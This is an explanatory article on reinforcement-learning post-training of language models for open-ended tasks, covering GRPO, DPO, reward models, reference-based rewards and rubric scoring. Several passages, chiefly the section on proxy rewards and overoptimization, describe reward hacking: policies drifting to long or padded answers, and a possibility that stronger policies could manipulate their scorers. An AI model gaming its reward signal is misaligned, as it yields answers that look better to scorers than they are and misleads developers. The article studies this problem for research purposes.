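# Training language models on their own answers when no answer key exists: reward models, rubrics and self-judging

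## How a model is trained on its own scored answers

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. After this training it can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. A second phase, post-training, turns it into an assistant. Developers first give the model good answers to imitate. Then the model writes its own answers, and the developers score them and adjust the model so that the high-scoring ones become more likely. This last method is a form of reinforcement learning.

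In mathematics and programming, a few lines of software can check an answer and score it. Software cannot check advice, criticism, analysis or research plans in this way, so the score has to come from a separate model trained to rate answers, a language model that applies written criteria, or the model being trained. All of these scorers make mistakes, and thousands of rounds of training on their scores can reinforce flaws in the answers as well as strengths.

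### The loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy. In each round, the policy receives a batch of questions and writes several answers to each, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A scorer gives every answer a number. An update then changes the policy's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The next round starts from the updated policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a large run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The run had 10,400 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

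Each update only shifts probability among answers the policy already sometimes produces. The loop supplies no answers better than the policy can write, so the policy learns about quality only from the score.

### Three kinds of question

How reliable the score is depends on the question. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, uses the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. The policy puts its final answer in a marked box, a program extracts it, and the reward is 1 if the box contains 77 and 0 otherwise. The formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests for equivalence with the key, so 0.5 matches 1/2. A coding task can have many correct solutions. If the task is to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, a program can run the function and check that the tenth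 is 55, and any function that passes the tests earns the reward. For this reason, the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, fits better than "ground truth rewards", which Lambert and his co-workers first planned to use.

For some questions, a program cannot mark the answer but can compare it with a reference answer. In one example from OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the task is to summarise a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man who wonders whether he is too old to start gymnastics. The dataset pairs each post with a short summary by its writer, so a program can use a metric such as ROUGE to count the words and phrases that a model's summary shares with the writer's. But a good summary may use quite different words, and the paper's abstract calls both ROUGE and the human summaries "rough proxies" for quality.

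If the task is instead to advise the man, a 28-year-old snowboarder, on whether to take up gymnastics, there is no answer key or reference reply. The scorer has only the question and the answer, and must weigh accuracy, completeness and tact. Much ordinary writing is like this. In *What is RLVR?*, the preface to an online book about checkable rewards, Kyars describes writing as "extremely unverifiable". The term "open-ended question" covers both the summary and the advice, since no program can mark either one right or wrong.

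### The objective

Whatever the source of the score, most methods start from the same objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\ y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ is an answer. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to question $x$. The score is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over questions and the policy's own answers. The first term is the average score.

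The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far it has moved. To estimate the divergence, one samples answers from the policy, divides each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If both models assign the same probability to every answer, the divergence is zero. If the starting model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy has moved to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.19.

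The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and have scores of 1 and 0. The better answer gets 73% of their combined probability when $\beta = 1$, 88% when $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.99% when $\beta = 0.1$, so with a small $\beta$ even a modest difference in score makes the model choose the better answer almost every time.

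Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and it stops the answers from collapsing into a single high-scoring one. In runs with checkable answers, developers have reduced the penalty or dropped it. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 for R1 and replaced the frozen copy with the latest policy every 400 updates, so the penalty limited how far the policy moved from the latest copy, but not how far it moved overall. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty as runs grew longer and rewards became harder to exploit. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also leaves it out. Lambert's explanation does not apply to open-ended questions, where the score usually comes from a learned scorer that becomes less accurate as the policy drifts.

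### GRPO

The objective leaves open how to improve the policy step by step. One popular method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods such as PPO train an extra model to estimate what score to expect, and use that estimate to decide whether an answer did well. GRPO replaces the estimate with the average score of the whole group of answers that the policy has just written to the same question. Each answer gets an advantage:

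$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Suppose four answers to one question score 2, 4, 4 and 6. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is the square root of 2, about 1.41. The advantages are then about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and the score gives no push to the two in the middle.

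A second device limits the size of the step. DeepSeek's R1 run sampled 8,192 answers at a time and made 16 updates from them, so by the later updates the policy was no longer quite the one that had written the answers. GRPO tracks the ratio $\rho_i$ between an answer's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

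averaged over the group, minus the KL penalty. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the answer that scored 6 brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and the answer that scored 2 brings none once its probability has fallen to 0.8 of what it was. In *DeepSeekMath* the ratio applies to each token (a word or piece of a word), but every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If an excellent answer contains one foolish paragraph, the update reinforces the paragraph too.

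Because only relative scores count, a scorer that gives every answer one point too many does no harm. But scores of 4.0, 4.1, 4.1 and 4.2 produce the same advantages as 2, 4, 4 and 6, so noise in the scorer can push the policy as hard as a real difference in quality. If all the answers score the same, the policy learns nothing from the group. Lambert describes a related bias with right-or-wrong scores, where dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right. A correct answer has an advantage of about 3.9 when it is the only one out of 16, compared with 1 when half are correct. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division, but the policy then learns less from a rare success on a hard question.

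### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a question $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, with no numerical scores. Of the four answers above, the ones that scored 6 and 2 would make a pair, but DPO would not use the size of the gap between their scores.

The derivation turns the exact solution of the objective around. If the best policy multiplies starting probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then one can read the score back from the policy, as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the question. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance that a rater prefers one answer depend only on the difference between two scores. In that difference the extra term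 cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to reduce, that contains no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

$\Delta_w$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over all the preference pairs, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so the bracket contains $\log \sigma(0)$ and the loss is about 0.69. If the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.5$, the loss falls to about 0.41. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates.

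DPO is simpler than GRPO and takes less compute, but its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. The loss can therefore fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. Lambert notes that the lost probability may go to text that appears in neither answer, though the practical effect is uncertain. The basic method also trains on a fixed set of pairs, often from an older policy or another model. Researchers can instead train in a loop, each time sampling new pairs from the current policy and having a person or a model choose between them.

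### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Training raises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality the developers want. To check whether the score still tracks that quality, they need a reference measure, which is a better measure of quality that they keep out of training. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises but quality does not. This doesn't require the model to intend anything, because if a flaw in the scorer favours some kind of answer, ordinary updates will make that kind more common.

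In an early experiment with summaries, OpenAI tested how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its output gets worse. Its researchers trained a reward model to predict which of two summaries people would prefer, then trained several policies against it with different strengths of KL penalty and asked human raters to assess the results. More optimisation improved the summaries up to a point, then made them worse. One of the worse summaries, of a post about gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". That failure was easy to spot, but the summaries people liked were also mildly distorted, because raters tended to favour longer ones and the policies drifted to the maximum length. After controlling for length, people preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 65% of the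 time, down from 70%.

DeepSeek ran into the same problem when it trained a policy with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, declined. Codeforces tests coding, so the decline is clearer evidence of damage to another skill than of a loss of helpfulness. To limit this risk, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage. It used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

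Many scorers for open-ended questions are judges, language models instructed to grade or compare answers. When a judge only accepts or rejects answers, its false-positive rate, the share of wrong or poor answers it accepts, is important. A rate that looks tolerable can badly harm training on hard questions. Suppose the policy answers 10 questions in 100 correctly, and the judge accepts all 10 of those answers and 10% of the other 90. Nine of the 19 rewarded answers are then wrong, and the update reinforces them as strongly as the right ones.

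### From human comparisons to open-ended tasks

Researchers first used human comparisons to train programs that played video games, and from 2019 they applied the idea to language models. OpenAI used it in 2020 to train models to write summaries. In March 2022 its InstructGPT set the standard recipe of imitation, a reward model and reinforcement learning, which was also used for ChatGPT. Human comparisons are expensive, so in Constitutional AI (2022) Anthropic had a language model make many of them, guided by written principles. The name RLVR dates from late 2024, when Lambert and his co-workers used checkable rewards to train a model called Tülu 3. OpenAI's o1 had already shown how much such training could achieve, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published a large-scale recipe with DeepSeek-R1. The amount of computing used for reinforcement learning has since grown greatly. In *From Classical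 RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts it at about 5% of the GPU-hours of pretraining for DeepSeek-R1, and at more than 1.7 times pretraining for Beam, a model from October 2026. Training with checkable rewards alone had left DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, weak at writing and open-domain questions, so DeepSeek brought back learned reward models for R1. Since then developers have increasingly tried to extend large-scale training to open-ended tasks, using reward models, judges that follow criteria written for each question, and the model's own judgments of its answers.

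## Separate reward models that score answers

A separate reward model usually scores answers to open-ended questions. It is typically a language model with an extra output layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, then usually keep it fixed while they use its scores to train the policy.

### Fitting scores to human choices

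Raters do not supply the scores. They see two answers to the same question and pick one, and training then finds scores that make their choices likely. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which also appears in the derivation of DPO:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. Suppose the two answers have scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that raters will choose the first answer 73% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

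$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss for this pair is 0.31 if the rater picks the first answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the second. Picking the second, less expected answer also changes the scores more, because the gradient on the score gap is 0.73, compared with 0.27 for the first. Over many raters, the gap settles where the predicted share of raters who pick the first answer matches the actual share.

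The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. A score of 1.2 means only that raters would tend to choose the answer over one with a lower score, not that the answer is good.

Comparisons also limit what the scores can represent. If 60% of raters choose the first answer, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is about 0.4, whether all the raters found the choice close or each strongly preferred one answer. If raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores fits all three choices. Comparisons also don't record the raters' reasons. When raters overlook a factual error in a fluent answer and choose it, training raises the score for fluency without lowering it for the error. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and subtle, hard-to-quantify preferences, with a smaller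 gain in capabilities.

### What happens when a policy optimises the score

OpenAI's experiment with summaries had shown that answers get worse when a policy optimises such a score too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), also at OpenAI, measured this effect more closely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality through many training runs would have required a huge number of human judgments, so they replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score, using the gold score as the measure of true quality.

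They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score, while the policy's weights stay the same. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Under both, the gold score first rose and later fell as the proxy score went on climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores followed two simple curves:

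$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how steeply quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ 0.2, the peak would come at $d=2.5$, or choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to the starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

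Noise explains part of the shortfall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus a random error, then selecting answers with high proxy scores partly selects answers whose errors raised their scores. When quality and error are both normally distributed with the same variance, only half of any gain in the proxy score reflects better quality. But this kind of noise can only slow the gold score's rise, not make it fall. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training pair, the proxy rewards length without limit, and the policy learns to write answers so long that extra words no longer help.

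Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Surprisingly, adding a KL penalty allowed a higher proxy score at a given divergence but no higher gold score, so it had much the same effect as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculate that collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model in each of $k$ rounds would add $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\log k$ to the final gold score if the coefficients stayed constant, but they did not test this.

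A gold model is an easier target than people because it labels every pair consistently, and the set-up leaves out labeling errors, such as raters choosing answers that only appear to do what they wanted. The policies of 2022 were also too weak to actively manipulate a scorer, and the authors warn that their curves may break down for policies that can.

Later work has found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve used for reinforcement learning to DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Dropping the reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimization, since the policy can overfit the comparisons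 directly.

The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. When comparisons are plentiful, the gain rises with the square root of the divergence, as in the earlier experiments. But $M$ comparisons can support only so much optimisation. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence, and a policy that moves further risks overoptimisation.

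To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. For the smallest proxy, growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. However, the experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and the team leaves tests with human raters and actual policy training to future work.

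### Reward models that write out their reasoning

If adding more comparisons improves a reward model only slowly, developers can instead use more computing power for each judgment. Running an ordinary scalar reward model again on the same answer doesn't help, because it returns the same number each time. A generative reward model writes a critique and states its scores in the text. Its output varies between attempts, so developers can combine the results.

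*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a model, DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion parameters. Given a question and one or more answers, it writes principles for judging the answers, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. The principles resemble a rubric, except that the reward model writes new ones during each judgment.

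A preliminary experiment suggested that good principles help and that models do not reliably write them unaided. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Gemma-2-27B, from the same model family as DeepSeek-GRM's base, picked the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with its own. It reached 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o, after the researchers kept only those that led to correct verdicts. GPT-4o's own principles made no difference to its accuracy.

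The new model first learns to imitate judgments written by an existing DeepSeek model. The existing model writes three judgments of each set of answers in a collection with known preferences. The researchers discard any judgment that doesn't give the preferred answer the highest score, and they drop a set as too easy if all three judgments do. They also collect some judgments after revealing the preferred answer, although these critiques sometimes take shortcuts. The new model trains on the remaining 186,000 examples and about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

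The next stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The model writes four judgments per case and receives a reward of 1 when the preferred answer gets the highest score and −1 when it does not. Training a reasoning reward model is therefore a form of RLVR in which recorded preferences serve as the answer key, and that key omits whatever the raters failed to notice.

Once trained, DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers up to 32 times, in shuffled order, and a program adds up the scores. A second, scalar model, called a meta reward model, estimates which critiques are sound, so that only the scores from the better half are added. The table compares these versions with a scalar Bradley–Terry model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base on compatible data. The figures are percentages of correct choices between answers, and the overall figure averages four benchmarks, including the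 one for checkable tasks.

| Scorer | Overall | Checkable tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scalar Bradley–Terry model | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments, filtered | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 71.3 | 57.6 |

A single written judgment beats the scalar model by only 1.3 points overall. Repetition and filtering add another 2.9 points. Repetition helps only if the scores vary. A hybrid model that wrote a critique and then output a number gained 0.3 points from eight attempts, because its number hardly changed even when the critique varied a lot.

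The scalar model remained more accurate on checkable tasks. For pairs of programs, a single judgment from DeepSeek-GRM was right 50.1% of the time, about chance, while the scalar model was right 68.8%. The paper suggests that scalar models pick up hidden features of the answers, whereas a written critique requires enough reasoning ability to examine the answers thoroughly.

The written judgments also take more computation than scalar scores, because a scalar model scores each answer in one pass and writes nothing. The run that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero had about 333,000 groups of answers, and judging each group 32 times in a run of that size would produce more than 10 million written critiques. Liu and colleagues concede that this inefficiency hinders the use of generative reward models in large training runs, though running the judgments in parallel limits the delay.

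A larger gap in the evidence is that DeepSeek-GRM's developers tested it on fixed sets of answers. They left its use in training a policy, where its accuracy may not hold up, to future work. Other developers have built reward models that reason, such as RM-R1 (2025), and a two-stage method called RLLM goes on to train a policy against such a model.

### Judging with a reference answer at hand

Giving DeepSeek-GRM a reference answer raised its accuracy on the checkable tasks from 59.8% to 91.6%. This is unsurprising when the reference contains the solution. The benefit is less obvious for open-ended questions, where the reference is only one of many good answers.

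Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether reference answers help judges, using 11 open models as judges and five sets of answer pairs that people had compared. GPT-4o wrote the references. With earlier prompts that included a reference but gave little guidance on using it, the judges agreed with people on 74% to 75% of pairs, hardly better than the 73.7% they reached with the paper's own no-reference prompt. A prompt with more explicit instructions raised agreement to 79.1%. The instructions were to check facts against the reference, compare how closely each answer matched its quality, and discourage material that went beyond it. Weaker judges generally gained more. Llama-3-8B improved from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and one mid-sized judge got slightly worse.

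The paper then used the method for training. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model than the policies, wrote reference answers to 60,000 instructions for about $40. Each policy first learned to imitate these references. It then wrote five answers to each instruction and compared all ten pairs itself with the reference in view, making 600,000 judgments in total. The best and worst answers to each instruction became a preference pair for DPO. For comparison, pairs were also chosen with other scorers, including ArmoRM, a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters.

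The results come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks where a GPT-4-class judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. AlpacaEval's scores include a correction for length. The models in the last four rows of the table all started from the policy that had imitated the references.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
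|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| DPO, word overlap with reference (ROUGE) | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| DPO, self-judging without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| DPO, self-judging with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| DPO, ArmoRM reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Much of the improvement comes from imitating a stronger model. Showing the reference to the judge adds a further 2.3 to 5.6 points over self-judging without it, enough to match or beat the trained reward model. This stage of training therefore needed no preference labels, but it did need good reference answers. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the references for the Llama policy, the gain over self-judging without a reference was 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

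Both benchmarks use language models as judges, and human raters might disagree with their scores. Shi and colleagues also found substantial gains in coding and mathematics for both policies, but a smaller benefit on creative tasks for Qwen. This fits the idea that a reference helps most when it works almost like an answer key.

### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

A program can also use a reference answer to score the policy's reasoning without a judge. After the policy writes its reasoning, the program measures how likely the policy is to give the reference answer next. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely earns a higher reward.

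Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, developed a method of this kind called VeriFree. The policy writes reasoning $z$ in response to question $x$. The program puts the reference answer $y^*$ where the policy's final answer would go and uses the probability $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$ as the reward. If only one exact string counts as correct, this equals the average reward from a program that checks for that string:

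$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\big]=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}$ equals 1 when the policy's answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Suppose that after some reasoning the policy would give the correct answer seven times in ten. A checker sees one sampled answer and returns 1 or 0, while VeriFree returns 0.7. The two agree on average, but VeriFree removes the randomness that comes from sampling the answer, and the VeriFree paper proves that the method's updates are never noisier than the checker's.

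VeriFree's update makes rewarded reasoning more likely. It also trains the policy to give the reference answer after that reasoning, with a weight equal to the reward. If the policy reasons its way to 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, VeriFree gives the example little weight. Two earlier methods would train the policy with full weight to write "6" anyway, which teaches it to give answers that contradict its reasoning.

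VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a separate verifier model, which decides whether an answer matches the reference, reached 65.9%. The two methods scored nearly the same with smaller models, so VeriFree's clearer advantage is that it doesn't need a second model in memory.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unlikely token can make it very low. Zhou and colleagues trained only on reference answers shorter than seven tokens. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, remove that limit by averaging the token probabilities instead. In their example, a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product increases fivefold, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, while the average barely changes,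 from 0.54 to 0.55. Averaging therefore lowers the score much less when the reference contains a synonym that the policy would not have chosen.

RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference gets with no reasoning, so that the policy gets no reward for answers that were easy to guess from the question. If a reference has an average probability of 0.5 without reasoning and 0.8 with it, the reward is 0.3. RLPR also leaves out questions on which all the policy's attempts get similar rewards.

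This training brought Qwen2.5-7B to an average of 53.6% on seven reasoning benchmarks. Rule-based checking of the same kind of answers reached 52.6%, a method with a trained verifier 52.0%, and Yu and colleagues' reproduction of VeriFree 49.4%. Averaging was crucial. When they used the likelihood of the whole answer instead, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

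These results extend training beyond mathematics and code, but mostly to questions with definite answers in subjects such as physics and chemistry. Advice and criticism are harder to score this way. In a page-long reference, each token's probability depends heavily on the reference text before it, so the policy's reasoning may have little effect on the average probability. If the reasoning leads to different but equally good advice, the reference becomes less likely and the reward falls.

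## Scoring against written criteria

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should do and which faults it should avoid. It doesn't prescribe the wording, whereas a reference answer gives the scorer only one version of a good answer. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program computes a score from the marks.

### From criteria to a score

Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. The judge's mark $g_k$ is 1 if the criterion's description fits the answer and 0 if it does not. One common formula adds the weights of the good points that are present to those of the faults that are absent, then divides by the total weight:

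$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The rubric for the man who wonders whether he is too old for gymnastics might give a weight of 5 to recommending a beginners' class for adults, 3 to explaining how to avoid injury, and −2 to claiming that nobody can start at 28. An answer that recommends the class, leaves out injuries and doesn't make the false claim scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

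HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, subtracts points for faults and divides by the total of the positive weights alone. The same answer would then score 5/8, or 0.625, and an answer with the fault and no good points would score −0.25. For any one question, the two formulas' scores differ only by a scale factor and a constant. GRPO therefore computes the same advantages from both, unless the program sets negative scores to zero.

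Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a question with an answer key is the simplest kind of rubric, with a single criterion that a program can check. They also tried a version without the formula, in which the judge reads all the criteria and their importance, then gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. This holistic version did best overall in their experiments, though it hides how much each criterion counted.

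### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, which has 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria. Because such work is slow and expensive, Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer to each question. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 units, but he should get about 150 at first to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric gives 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units and 4 for explaining the partial dose. A judge needs much less medical knowledge to apply these criteria than to assess the answer unaided.

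The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers to each question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Holistic rubric scoring beat training on a plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. One list of generic criteria for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question. The HealthBench figure needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini also judged that test, which itself uses rubrics. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there doesn't have this problem.

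A second experiment compared sources of criteria. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---:|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Plain rating | 23.9 |
| Rating with a reference answer in view | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9 |

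A rubric added 8.1 points to the plain rating without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. Models wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' when they had a reference answer, and less useful ones when they didn't. The choice of model to write the rubrics made less difference. Among six models without references, scores ranged from 31.1% with the weakest rubrics to 34.2% with the best, which GPT-4o wrote.

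Keeping only the rubric's essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about faults left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write poor criteria about faults because writing good ones requires predicting the policy's mistakes.

### Criteria that change during training

One remedy is to write criteria after the policy has made its mistakes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, so it gives full marks both to a direct answer and to one that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. Someone writing the rubric in advance is unlikely to think of forbidding that fact.

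In this method, each question starts with a human-written rubric. At every training step, a separate model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. About eight new criteria remain after it merges duplicates, and the judge uses them alongside the original ones. Some target padding, such as one that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration".

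The paper gives a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Let $g_U$ be the update that true quality would produce and $g_R$ the update from the rubric. Then

$$\|g_U-g_R\|\;\le\;C\,\|w_I\|_1$$

where $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric and $C$ depends on the policy. Each missing criterion that the method finds lowers this limit on the error. The argument assumes that true quality is itself a weighted sum of criteria, which later work disputes.

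Compared with fixed human-written rubrics, the best version of the method raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 55.0%, and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 36.2% to 38.1%. After correcting for answer length, the AlpacaEval gain from changing rubrics was much smaller, from 28.0% to 30.4% or 31.5%, depending on which earlier policy supplied the comparison. Training with fixed rubrics had raised the raw win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the corrected rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%, so that raw gain may come almost entirely from longer answers.

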